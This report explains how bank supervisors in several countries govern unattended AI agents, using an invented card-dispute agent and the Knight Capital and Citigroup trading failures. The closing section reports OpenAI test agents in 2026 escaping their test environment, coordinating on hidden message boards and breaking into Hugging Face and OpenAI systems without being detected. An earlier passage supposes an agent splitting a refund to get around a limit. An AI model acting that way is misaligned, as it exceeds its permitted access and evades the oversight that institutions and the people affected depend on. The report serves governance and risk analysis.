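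Canada's guideline has a broader scope. Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in final form in September 2025, applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, from 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Institutions must rate the risk of each model and can use its level of autonomy as one factor. A Canadian bank with a dispute agent has until May 2027 to add the agent to its inventory, rate it and arrange a review.

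In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for AI itself, so a bank would not need to argue over whether an agent is a model. They would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to that rating, from development through to retirement. Firms would have 12 months from the final version to comply. Breaching the authority's guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can consider how well a firm has followed them when it assesses the firm's risk.

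| Regime | Firms in scope | Force and dates | Does it cover the dispute agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Non-binding guidance since 17 April 2026 | No |
| US: OCC framework | Banks that the OCC supervises | Aid for examiners since 4 November 2026 | Yes, but it sets no expectations |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks with permission to use their own capital models | Supervisory expectation since 17 May 2024 | Probably |
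| Canada: E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory expectation from 1 May 2027 | Yes, as an AI model |
| Singapore: AI guidelines | All financial institutions | Proposed in November 2025, with 12 months to comply after the final version | Yes, by name |

### Where the method strains

An agent is easy to add to the model inventory but much harder to validate, because the usual validation techniques are designed for models that take in data and return a number.

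Validators can check a fraud score by comparing one output with one outcome, but the dispute agent takes a series of steps on each case and can reach the right result for a bad reason. For example, it might refund a customer who deserved it without opening the merchant's evidence. A validator who looks only at refunds would pass that case, and the same shortcut would later pay a fraudster. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If the agent takes eight steps on each dispute and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, about 8% of disputes, or roughly 300 a night, will contain at least one wrong step, although many of those errors would not change the result.

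The outcome may be hard to establish. A bank usually finds out within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, because the cardholder complains. But when the agent wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, nothing in the data marks the refusal as an error. The bank has to ask experienced staff to decide a sample of the refused claims again from scratch.

An agent may also handle the same case differently each time it sees it. With a conventional scoring model, validators can run the developers' data and expect to get the developers' results. Suppose the dispute agent handles a certain kind of claim correctly nine times in ten. A validator who tests one such claim once has a 90% chance of seeing no error, but if 300 of these claims arrive in a night, the agent will mishandle about 30. Validators therefore need to repeat each test and use statistics to decide how many times.

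The harm the dispute agent can do also depends on what its tools, such as the payment system, allow. If an engineer raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the most the agent could pay out in 4,000 refunds rises from $800,000 to $8 million. An inventory that tracks only models won't show this change, because the model is still the same. A change to the agent's written instructions can matter just as much.

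Most banks build agents on a model that belongs to a supplier. Because the supplier may withhold its code and data, SR 26-2 advises banks to learn what they can about such a model and monitor its results. If the supplier updates the model every few months, a validation done in January may no longer describe the model in use by March. A bank can ask to stay on a fixed version and rerun its tests before moving to the next one, but only while the supplier keeps the old version available. Rules on outside suppliers cover what the contract should provide.

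### Do the old principles suffice?

Firms disagree, sometimes within the same meeting. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers, separate from the PRA's October sessions, and published a summary in February 2026. Several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They thought that tracing how a model's inputs lead to its outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for the most complex models, and they wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of whole systems.

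Yet participants at all three roundtables supported the PRA's existing framework. Several called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. These firms had an interest in lighter rules, and the summary gives no names or numbers. Even so, a firm can consistently think that its validators' habits are out of date and that the principles are flexible enough to allow new ones.

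Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, advises banks in *The Fed Just Told You the Price of the Light Touch* to extend SR 11-7 to their most important AI systems instead of setting up a new committee and policy. Where SR 11-7 doesn't fit, as when outputs vary between runs or the bank did not train the model, he recommends that the bank document the gap and the control that makes up for it. He believes examiners reward banks more for admitting gaps than for pretending to have none. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, a September 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, likewise argues that examiners have the tools they need.

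Meghji wrote after the agencies had replaced SR 11-7 and excluded agents from its successor, so his recommendations go beyond the guidance. They are good advice for the dispute agent, because an inventory, a named owner and an independent critic who can delay a launch are useful for any system that can lose money, whether or not it produces a number.

The two sides differ mainly over what validation means. Nobody can fully validate the dispute agent if that requires explaining how the model turns inputs into outputs, but validation is possible, with different work, if it means getting independent evidence of how the system behaves, including when it fails. Supervisors have been moving towards this broader meaning. SR 26-2 says that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than examining its theory. Morrison Foerster describe the OCC's framework as letting banks adapt the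 scope, frequency and independence of validation to a system that varies between runs or that a supplier updates continuously.

A bank could use that flexibility to excuse having little evidence. "Adapted" validation might mean 5,000 repeated test disputes designed by an independent team, or a demonstration by the supplier. The US documents set no minimum. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, left the matter open in a May speech quoted by The Daily Record, saying that supervisors "should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

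### What file would an examiner ask for?

In London, an examiner applying SS1/23 could start with the agent's inventory entry and ask why the bank assigned the agent to its tier. The examiner would then want the development record, the independent validation report and the monitoring results since launch. The most revealing document might be the validators' list of problems, with the date each was fixed. If the list is empty, the agent may be very good, or the validators may not have challenged it effectively.

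From May 2027, a Canadian examiner could ask for much the same file, with a risk rating that takes the agent's autonomy into account. Singapore's proposed guidelines would also require the bank to explain how heavily it relies on the agent. The bank might then have to say whether its card department could still settle 4,000 disputes by hand if the agent had to stop for a week.

US model-risk guidance gives an examiner no basis to demand a validation report on the agent. The examiner can ask for the fraud score's file under SR 26-2 and then ask how the bank chose controls for everything the guidance leaves out. The bank needs a written answer that states what the agent may do, who approved it, what limits apply to it, who can stop it and what the tests found. Most of this would also be in the London file, so a bank that operates in both countries has little reason to keep a weaker file in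 New York.

Wherever it operates, the bank should describe the whole process in the file, not only the AI model. The entry for the dispute agent should identify the version of the supplier's model, the instructions the bank gave it, the systems it can call and the limits on each. When any of these changes, someone should decide whether the last validation still holds. If the file lists a $200 refund limit but the payment system now allows $2,000, an examiner will find a control failure without reviewing any disputes.

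## What do operational-risk and accountability rules add?

Operational-risk rules apply to what a bank does, whatever technology it uses. US model-risk guidance excludes the dispute agent, but settling card disputes is still a service the bank provides. If the agent pays a refund twice, the bank has an operational loss, just as if a clerk had made the mistake. Accountability rules make people responsible for the process, and those people can't pass that responsibility on to the agent or to the company that built its model.

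### The Basel principles

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards that national authorities implement for their own banks. Its *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk*, last revised in 2021, says that automated processes make fewer errors than manual ones but bring risks of their own, which a bank has to govern.

The principle on change matters first for the dispute agent. Before the agent takes over from clerks, the bank should assess the new risks, choose controls and decide whether the remaining risk fits within limits the board has approved. The evidence for this is an approval dated before the agent's first night, since one written a month later mostly shows that nobody assessed the risks in time.

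The principles also call for self-assessments, in which staff list what could go wrong and how well the controls would handle it. They call for records of what did go wrong as well, so an examiner can compare the assessments with actual events. If the card department estimated that duplicate refunds would cost $5,000 a year and the agent then overpaid $240,000 in one night, the examiner will question the department's other estimates too.

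However, the principles set no maximum error rate or minimum number of tests, so two banks could follow them faithfully and end up with very different controls.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is much more specific. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers the technology they depend on, including an AI model that a supplier runs on its own computers.

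DORA requires firms to record incidents and report the major ones. For banks, the requirement also covers any unplanned event that harms payment services, whether or not technology caused it. A bank therefore can't avoid reporting by arguing that the agent's software was running normally when the agent paid the wrong people.

An incident is major if it affects critical services, which include any financial service that needs a licence, and crosses at least two of six thresholds:

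- Scale: for example, more than 10% of the customers who use the service, or more than 10% of its usual daily transactions.
- Cost: more than €100,000, without subtracting any money the bank recovers.
- Time: the incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than two.
- Geography: it affects two or more EU countries.
- Data: lost or corrupted data harms the firm's business or its ability to comply with the rules.
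- Reputation: for example, it attracts press coverage or repeated complaints.

A malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss is enough even if no second threshold is met. The bank also has to consider smaller incidents together if they have the same apparent cause and occur at least twice in six months. This is useful when an agent makes the same small mistake every few weeks.

Incident records show an examiner when a fault began and when the bank noticed it. A long gap suggests that the bank's detective controls didn't work, even if the fault cost little.

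DORA also requires firms to arrange, at least once a year, independent testing of all systems that support critical or important functions. Supervisors select some larger firms for a tougher test, usually every three years, in which hired attackers try to break into live systems. Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts that also lists the subcontractors behind its important services. If the bank buys its model through a cloud company, the register should show both the cloud company and the model's developer.

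### The UK's operational-resilience rules

British regulators require a firm to identify its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or threaten market integrity (Mills, 2026, *The Mills Review*). The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service, the most disruption it could allow before that harm occurs.

The invented bank would surely list card payments as an important business service. It might also list disputes, because a customer who loses their whole balance to a thief may be unable to pay the rent until the refund arrives. It could then set a tolerance of one business day for refunding unauthorised payments. To show that it can stay within that limit, the bank maps the people, systems and suppliers behind the service and tests severe but plausible scenarios, such as a three-day outage at the model's supplier.

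The scenario would also test whether the bank has enough staff. If a clerk needs ten minutes to settle a dispute from scratch, a night's 4,000 cases take 667 hours, or about 83 clerks working an eight-hour shift. A plan for "manual processing" won't cover all of those cases if the bank dismissed most of those clerks when it bought the agent. The bank might still stay within its tolerance by having 20 clerks deal with unauthorised payments first and leaving disputes over late parcels for later in the week.

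The rules are better suited to an agent that stops working than to one that keeps working and makes mistakes. Every impact tolerance must include a length of time, but an agent that pays each refund five times is, in a sense, always available. A firm can add other measures to its tolerance, however. The bank could set a maximum number of wrong payments and test whether it would detect and stop a faulty agent before the agent reached that number.

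The bank must also write a self-assessment of its resilience, which the board approves and the regulators can request. It has to satisfy both the FCA and the PRA. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the two regulators are coordinating better on AI but are not yet fully aligned.

### Who answers under the Senior Managers regime?

The UK's Senior Managers regime also holds named executives responsible. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business they answer for. At a large bank, the chief operations officer usually answers for technology and internal operations, while another executive may answer for the card business.

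Senior managers have what the law calls a duty of responsibility. A regulator can fine a manager or ban them from the industry if it shows that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement,
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where that happened, and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

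The regulator bears the burden of proof for all three. In 2013 Parliament legislated to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect.

The FCA's guidance on reasonable steps considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they made proper enquiries before reaching a conclusion, and how quickly they acted on warnings. It also allows a manager to delegate work, but they should choose someone competent and continue to oversee them. The guidance was written for delegation to people. A manager can't interview an AI agent or rely on its professional qualifications, so they have to rely on test results, limits and monitoring reports instead.

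The manager doesn't have to prove anything, but she is in a weak position if she has no records. The FCA would ask what she knew about the agent and when, then compare her answers with emails, committee minutes and test reports.

A British case shows that executives cannot simply rely on a supplier. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Another company in the same banking group had built the platform and ran it. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately managed the supplier's risks. The PRA acted under a conduct rule closely related to the duty of responsibility. The platform did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts an AI model supplier's assurance that an update is safe would be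 making a similar mistake.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Mills how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His review, published in July 2026 after 140 written submissions, ranks uses of AI by what is left for people to do:

| Level | Human role | Does the Senior Managers regime still work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: uses AI as a tool | Yes |
| 2 | Collaborator: works alongside AI | Yes |
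| 3 | Consultant: decides after AI recommends | Yes, but people may need to challenge the AI's output |
| 4 | Approver: authorises actions that AI prepares | Yes, but oversight becomes harder |
| 5 | Observer: monitors while AI acts within set limits | Under pressure, because control is hard to evidence |

The dispute agent is at level 5 or slightly past it. Even at that level, Mills assumes that a person is monitoring, and nobody monitors this agent until morning. The review describes accountability at level 5 as still clear but harder to exercise, and meaningful human control as likely to be difficult to demonstrate. The invented bank could easily name its responsible executive, but it might struggle to show that she had any real control at 03:00.

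None of the firms that responded argued for changing the accountability model. They wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps for a delegated or autonomous system. Mills agreed that clearer guidance would help, and recommended that the FCA strengthen its expectations for how firms show they are in control. The measures he had in mind include testing that continues after launch, controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds, and governance processes for acting on the problems found.

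Mills thought full autonomy was unlikely to be compatible with the current rules or acceptable to British society. He also noted that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, and responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. His recommendations do not bind firms, and the FCA decides which to adopt.

The review also recommended that the FCA use AI to monitor firms almost continuously, with human supervisors still deciding when to intervene. If the FCA does this, a bank might one day supply a stream of data on its agent's refunds as well as a file. The format and quality of its records would then matter every night, not only before an inspection.

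### What the FCA has published since

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice. A parliamentary committee had recommended practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers. The guidance covers customers and the Consumer Duty, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Latham expects closer supervision of AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

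David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that other lawyers nevertheless warn of supervisory and enforcement action over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. If both views are right, executives could face penalties under a standard that they still find unclear. Their best protection is to write down, before launch, what steps they considered reasonable and why.

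The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out the regulator's expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management, even when another company supplies the technology. Firms should also consider the operational resilience of their suppliers' services. The FCA has not yet settled how much evidence those accountable for an unattended agent need, but more detail may follow from the "Agentic Policy Sprint" it plans with technology companies, financial firms and policymakers.

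### The duty to supervise at US brokers

The United States has no equivalent regime for bank executives, but brokers have a duty to supervise. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Firms must write down their procedures and name the people who carry them out. The procedures must cover each type of business as well as each employee, so a broker can't leave out an AI agent just because it isn't a person.

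FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists several risks of AI agents. Agents may act without human validation and approval or exceed the authority their users intended, and their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do.

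The report creates no new duties and does not prohibit unattended agents, but an examiner could ask a broker how its existing supervisory system deals with those risks. If the invented bank's brokerage arm used a similar agent to correct trading errors overnight, it would need written procedures saying who reviews the corrections, how soon, and what that person does when a correction looks wrong.

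### A model the bank did not build

A bank has to answer for its supplier's model even when it can't examine how the model works. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* reports that the FCA called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks. The law firm Herrington Carmichael's guide, *FCA approach to AI*, directs firms that rely on outside AI to SYSC 8 on outsourcing and SYSC 15A on operational resilience in the FCA's handbook.

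Much of the bank's evidence therefore depends on its contract. DORA requires contracts for services that support a critical or important function to give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. UK rules ask for similar rights in material outsourcing. An auditor can use these rights to check who has access to customers' data, how the supplier approves updates and whether it tells customers about faults. But an audit is unlikely to show why the model refused a particular $40 claim, because even the supplier's engineers may not know. The bank has to test the agent on the bank's own disputes to get that kind of assurance.

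Large suppliers rarely want every customer to send its own auditors, so banks often share an audit or accept an independent auditor's report. A type 2 report on the supplier's controls is useful if it covers the service the bank uses and the period under review. It usually also lists controls that the customer must operate. If the report assumes that each customer restricts what its agent can access, but the bank has given its agent access to every account, the report is little evidence that the agent was under control.

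Notice of changes may matter more than audit rights. If the bank stays on a fixed version of the model, its contract should set a minimum notice period before the supplier withdraws that version, and require prompt warning of any faults. If the bank needs six weeks to rerun its tests and fix any problems they reveal, 30 days' notice is too short, and it would need to negotiate a longer period or test faster.

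DORA also requires an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions, and a contract that keeps the service running during a transition. The bank might plan to switch to another supplier's model, but it would have to test that model on its own disputes before it could rely on the plan.

A good contract cannot remove the risk created when many banks depend on the same supplier. Mills points out that an outage or a degraded model could affect all of them at once, and that individual firms may be unable to fix this alone. EU and UK authorities can designate the most important suppliers for direct oversight. The EU's first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Banks keep their own responsibilities even when a supplier is designated.

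### Can outside assessors fill the gap?

Two of the main model developers have started to give outside evaluators closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

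These arrangements can produce evidence that a bank could not collect itself. An assessor with inside access may be able to check whether the developer tested a model as it said it did, or whether its public account of the risks matches its internal data. METR has publicly disagreed with a developer that gave it access. In November it wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This public disagreement makes METR's reports more credible than a supplier's marketing. But the developer still decides whom to admit and on what terms, whereas a bank cannot withdraw an examiner's access because it rests on law.

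The assessors' findings provide much less evidence about the dispute agent. They cover the developer and its models, but the bank's process also includes the bank's instructions to the agent, the payment system, the $200 limit and the alarms. A model that shows assessors no sign of deception could still misread the bank's refund policy. The assessors may also have examined a different version of the model from the one the bank runs.

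An unfavourable report on a model could be more useful to a bank than a favourable one, because it could give the bank a specific behaviour to test for, and the bank would have to run all its own tests even after a favourable report. For example, if an assessor found that the model tends to work around restrictions when it can't finish a task, the bank would have a reason to test whether its agent splits a $300 refund into two payments of $150. An executive who had read the report and ordered no such test would find it hard to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

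### The agent fails at 02:00

Suppose that at 02:00 the payment system starts confirming refunds late. The agent treats each delay as a failure and sends the refund again, so it pays every customer five times. The $200 limit doesn't stop this, because no single payment exceeds it.

The agent settles 500 disputes an hour at $30 each, so by 02:00 it has correctly paid out $60,000. It then pays out $75,000 an hour, of which only $15,000 is owed. If nothing stops it, it handles another 2,000 disputes by 06:00 and overpays $240,000. A hard limit of $150,000 on the night's total would stop payments at about 03:12, after another 600 disputes and $72,000 in overpayments.

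#### What must the bank report?

The hard limit might also determine whether an EU bank's incident counts as major under DORA. With or without the limit, the incident crosses the scale threshold if the affected service is dispute refunds, since 600 cases are 15% of a normal night. Only the version without the limit clearly crosses the €100,000 cost threshold too. The bank with the limit could still have to report if the incident lasted more than 24 hours or affected customers in two EU countries. If a bank defined the service as all card payments, the disputes would be a tiny share either way, so an examiner may well question that definition.

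| Rule | Who must be told | How soon | Does the failure qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA, major incidents | The national supervisor, which informs the European Central Bank if the bank is a significant one | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Probably without the $150,000 limit, perhaps not with it |
| UK: general duty to notify | The FCA and the PRA | Immediately, if the matter is serious | A cautious bank would call that morning in either case |
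| UK: major payment incidents | The FCA | Within 4 hours of detection | Probably not, because the thresholds are higher |
| US: serious computer incidents at banks | The bank's main federal regulator | Within 36 hours of determining that the incident qualifies | Probably not, unless it seriously disrupts the bank's services |

Suppose the EU bank has no limit and no alarm, and its staff discover the overpayments at 09:00. If they classify the incident as major at 11:00, the first notification is due by 15:00. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report explaining the cause is due within a month of the fuller one. The bank must also tell affected customers without undue delay, preferably before it takes the extra money back from their accounts.

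An alarm would have alerted the bank to the fault hours earlier, and the 24-hour reporting period would have started then. Without one, the bank has more time to report, but its report will show that the agent overpaid customers for four hours and that nobody knew for another three.

The UK's general duty to notify regulators has no fixed monetary threshold. It covers serious harm to customers or the firm, and anything else the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. More structured rules, with initial, intermediate and final reports, are due to take effect in March 2027. If the agent also sent letters to the wrong customers, the bank might have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

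#### Which executive answers for it?

At a UK bank, the statements of responsibilities should establish in advance which executive is accountable. The chief operations officer would probably answer for this failure, since it arose between the agent and the payment system. If the agent had instead followed a refund policy that was unfair to customers, the executive in charge of cards would be more likely to answer for it. Two executives may share responsibility, but if each believed the other was responsible for the agent, the bank also has a governance failure.

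One night's failure does not prove that the bank broke a rule or that its executive failed in her duty. Her position depends largely on what she did beforehand. If a tester had reported in March that nothing prevented duplicate refunds, and by November she had neither fixed the problem nor recorded a reason for accepting it, the FCA would have a strong case. She would be much safer if she had approved the $150,000 limit, seen the results of its tests and received a call at 03:12 when it stopped the payments.

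In the EU, DORA makes the bank's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for technology risk, and national law decides what penalties its members may face. In the United States, no rule designates a responsible executive in advance, but an examiner using the OCC's framework would ask the bank to name one. The model's supplier would not be accountable to any of these supervisors for the bank's refunds. The bank might recover some of its losses from the supplier if their contract allows it, but that would be difficult here because the late confirmations came from the bank's own payment system.

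## What have failures of unattended systems shown?

Share trading is where supervisors have longest accepted machines that act faster than people can. Trading software can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, so nobody approves them individually. Two failures there ended in penalties, and the supervisors published detailed findings about the missing controls. In 2026 two AI developers published accounts of their own failures, which involved many of the same weaknesses.

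### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, settled the case.

Knight used a program called a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was to open on 1 August. The new code was to replace an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere in the program and did not retest the old function. If the function was switched on again,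 it would send orders without end.

A technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started the old function.

One of Knight Capital's servers received 212 customer orders and, in about 45 minutes, turned them into millions of orders and 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

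From 08:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the old function. These could have served as a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The screen for monitoring positions gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians left the router connected while they looked for the cause, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began running the old function too.

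#### What the SEC penalised

Knight paid $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The sum was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the findings matter more to other firms than the fine does. The SEC did not penalise the technician's slip. It penalised Knight for lacking:

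- a check at the point where orders left the router, such as a comparison of orders going out with orders that had come in
- a limit on the whole firm's exposure that would stop orders automatically
- written procedures for installing code on the router
- guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market
- reviews that asked whether the router itself could fail.

The mistake in Knight's reviews is the one a bank could most easily repeat. When the rule came in, Knight's compliance staff listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked as intended, which couldn't show whether any were missing. In auditors' terms, they looked at operating effectiveness and largely skipped design.

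Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

The refund failure at 02:00 in the invented bank resembles Knight's failure. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Likewise, the bank's ledger might show that a customer had already received her $30 while the agent kept paying her.

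### The rules for automated trading

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, so it was already in force when Knight failed. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges. According to the SEC order, a broker needs controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, are duplicates, or have an obviously wrong price or size. The limits must apply to totals as well as single orders. The broker must manage these controls directly and exclusively, with narrow exceptions, so it can't simply trust a customer's software.

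The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that the omission was a drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

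The EU's rules, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (known as RTS 6), are more detailed. They took effect in January 2018, and Britain copied them into its own law when it left the EU. RTS 6 does not apply to card disputes, but most of its requirements have an obvious counterpart there.

| What RTS 6 requires of a trading firm | A counterpart at the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Testing of algorithms before use, separately from live trading | Test disputes on a copy of the payment system |
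| Limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages | The $200 limit, plus a maximum number of payments an hour |
| A throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a named employee restarts it | A stop after the first refund on any dispute |
| A kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once | A way to cancel refunds that are still in the queue |
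| Real-time alerts within five seconds of the event | An alarm seconds after the first duplicate refund |
| A yearly self-assessment and validation report | A yearly review that looks for missing controls as well as broken ones |

The throttle is the most useful of these for the dispute agent, because it addresses repetition.

RTS 6 also requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time while the firm is sending orders. This is an exception to the general position that EU and UK law does not require a person to be watching. A bank can apply the controls in RTS 6 to its overnight agent, but it can't cite European trading rules as a precedent for leaving a process unattended overnight.

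### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London trading firm was present and approved a mistaken order. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how an unavailable price feed made the error harder to see. Before proceeding, the trader checked one figure on the screen, which normally showed the basket's value. Without the feed, the software substituted a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million. The trader saw the 58 million they expected and clicked "Execute".

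A pop-up then presented 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader overrode the rest, including a warning at the bottom of the list about the size of the whole basket. That warning showed only that the system lacked the data to calculate the total.

Automatic controls stopped most of the order, blocking $255 billion before it reached the trading algorithm and later suspending orders worth another $163 billion. The algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

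The firm had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The block on each share was $2 billion, which the firm cut to $250 million after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. A bank could easily make the same mistake if it raised its agent's limits for the Christmas rush and forgot to lower them in January.

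#### Two monitoring teams missed it

The team that normally monitored the firm's own algorithmic orders was on leave for a bank holiday. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. When share prices fell, the desk's staff checked newswires to find out why. A second team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

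The trader found the error while checking something else. A risk screen should have shown that the desk held about $1.1 billion more in shares than it owed, but it showed a growing shortfall of $800 million.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, called it the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order passed through all of them. The invented bank could make the same mistake. Its agent and payment system might each pass every separate test, and the late confirmations that caused the five-fold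 refunds would appear only when the two ran together.

The case partly supports both sides of the argument about human approval. The trader's clicks let the order through, whereas the hard blocks worked. But the trader also cancelled roughly $26 billion of active orders that no automatic control had stopped. The trader noticed the problem because they knew what position the desk should have had. Nobody is there to notice this in an unattended process, so the bank has to write down the expected position in advance and have software compare it with the actual figures while the process runs.

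### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers test how well their models can break into computer systems, so that they know what safeguards a model needs. They run these tests in environments they intend to keep separate from the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had entered other organisations' real systems.

#### OpenAI

According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the company's test environment had not been isolated since May. By the end of May, agents in training had reached the internet and were leaving one another messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately, with no way to contact one another. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had described the environment as "highly isolated".

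An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents caused an outage. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the affected system and let testing resume, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' message board was. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

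Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. It did not yet know which AI model was responsible, as the software developer Willison noted in his account. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and a security alert there set off an investigation on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise its test was behind the Hugging Face breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. Hugging Face had found the attack before OpenAI did, and more than seven weeks had passed since the first sign.

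OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran the software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though that finding has the benefit of hindsight.

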